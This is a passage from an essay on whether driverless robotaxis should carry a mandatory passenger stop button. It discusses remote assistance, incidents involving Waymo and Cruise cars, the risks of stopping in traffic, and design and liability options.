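Remote staff can do somewhat more. NHTSA says in a letter on the demonstration exemption that Zoox's "TeleGuidance tacticians" monitor the rides for safety. Waymo's staff answer queries from the car, such as whether a lane is closed, and can suggest a path around an obstacle. They do not steer or brake the car remotely, and the system can reject their suggestions.

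Remote assistance suits a car that has stopped or is driving slowly. At 50 km/h, a car travels 139 metres in the ten seconds that a remote operator might need to understand an unfamiliar scene. Remote assistance cannot replace an emergency override at that speed, however good the connection.

Remote staff can also make mistakes or receive too many requests at once. In 2021 a Waymo car carrying a passenger in Chandler, Arizona, got stuck at a row of traffic cones, and Waymo later said its remote staff had given the car incorrect guidance. The car moved off again while a roadside crew was trying to reach it. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights at once, and the delays left some of them blocking the street. The French ethics committee had warned that remote operators might face several incidents at the same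 time.

In December 2024, a passenger on his way to an airport in Arizona filmed his Waymo car repeatedly circling a car park while he asked a support agent to stop it. Waymo said the delay lasted about five minutes. Nobody was hurt, but the passenger was a healthy adult with a working phone. The same delay could be much worse for someone having a stroke.

People outside can stop a robotaxi more easily than the passenger can make it drive on. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo car and demanded the phone number of the woman inside. The car waited, as it should for any pedestrian. A stop button would not have helped her. She might have wanted to drive away, but a control that let passengers push a car towards people would be far too dangerous. In Los Angeles, a man climbed into a Waymo car after a passenger got out and tried to drive it away. He failed, and police arrested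 him. A steering wheel can therefore invite misuse even in a car that does not let passengers drive.

### Making a stop function compulsory

The best argument for a mandatory stop function is that passengers have reasons to stop that the driving system cannot detect. They may be ill, smell burning, or feel threatened by a stranger in the car. A car without such a function fails, in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, to track some important human reasons. Even AI4People, which considers an override unnecessary at level 5, leaves room for this kind of interface.

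A legal requirement could help passengers even though companies already offer something similar. A passenger who hails a robotaxi cannot easily check beforehand how it responds to a request to stop. If every company put the control in the same place and marked it with the same symbol, passengers could find it in an emergency, and blind passengers would benefit most.

The main objection is that stopping can put passengers in more danger than they were in before, for example in the fast lane of a motorway, on a level crossing or in a tunnel. The break-even calculation depends heavily on where the car stops. In an invented example, stopping lowers the risk of a crash by 0.2 when the car is in trouble. If an unnecessary stop at the roadside adds 0.002 to the risk, stops reduce crashes overall as long as at least about one in a hundred is justified. If an unnecessary stop in a traffic lane adds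 0.05, at least one in five has to be justified. The calculation leaves out illness and threats, which may be the most common good reasons for pressing the button.

On many trains, pulling the emergency handle in a tunnel alerts the driver, who can carry on to a safer place before stopping. A robotaxi could likewise immediately acknowledge a passenger's request to stop, tell her where it will stop, and connect her to an agent.

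This solution depends on the system choosing a good place to stop. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Pulling over is the right response to most problems, but the robotaxi had not recognised that she was underneath. When it tried to pull over, it dragged her about six metres and made her injuries worse.

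A button that acts directly on the brakes, as in industrial machinery, would still work if the software failed, but it would stop the car wherever it was, even with a lorry close behind. If the software carries out the stop, it can take account of traffic, but the passenger depends on it working. A car could have both, with one control to request a stop at the roadside and a protected one, perhaps under a cover, to brake in the lane. However, two controls are harder to understand in a panic, and regulators would want trials with passengers of different ages and abilities before requiring both.

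Interference by others is easier to manage. Children and drunk passengers will press the button for fun, and in a shared vehicle one person can delay everybody. Bus and train operators deal with this by recording misuse and fining people for it. A passenger who wants to rob another could also use the button to stop the car in a lonely place, so pressing it should always open a line to support staff. Controls that work from outside the car are riskier, because a criminal who got past the identity check could stop a car or move it with someone inside.

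A mandatory button could also make the passenger a moral crumple zone, blamed after a crash for not pressing it. Passengers in a driverless car have no duty to watch the road, and many would not recognise a dangerous manoeuvre in time. A law that requires the button should therefore state that nobody is at fault for failing to use it.
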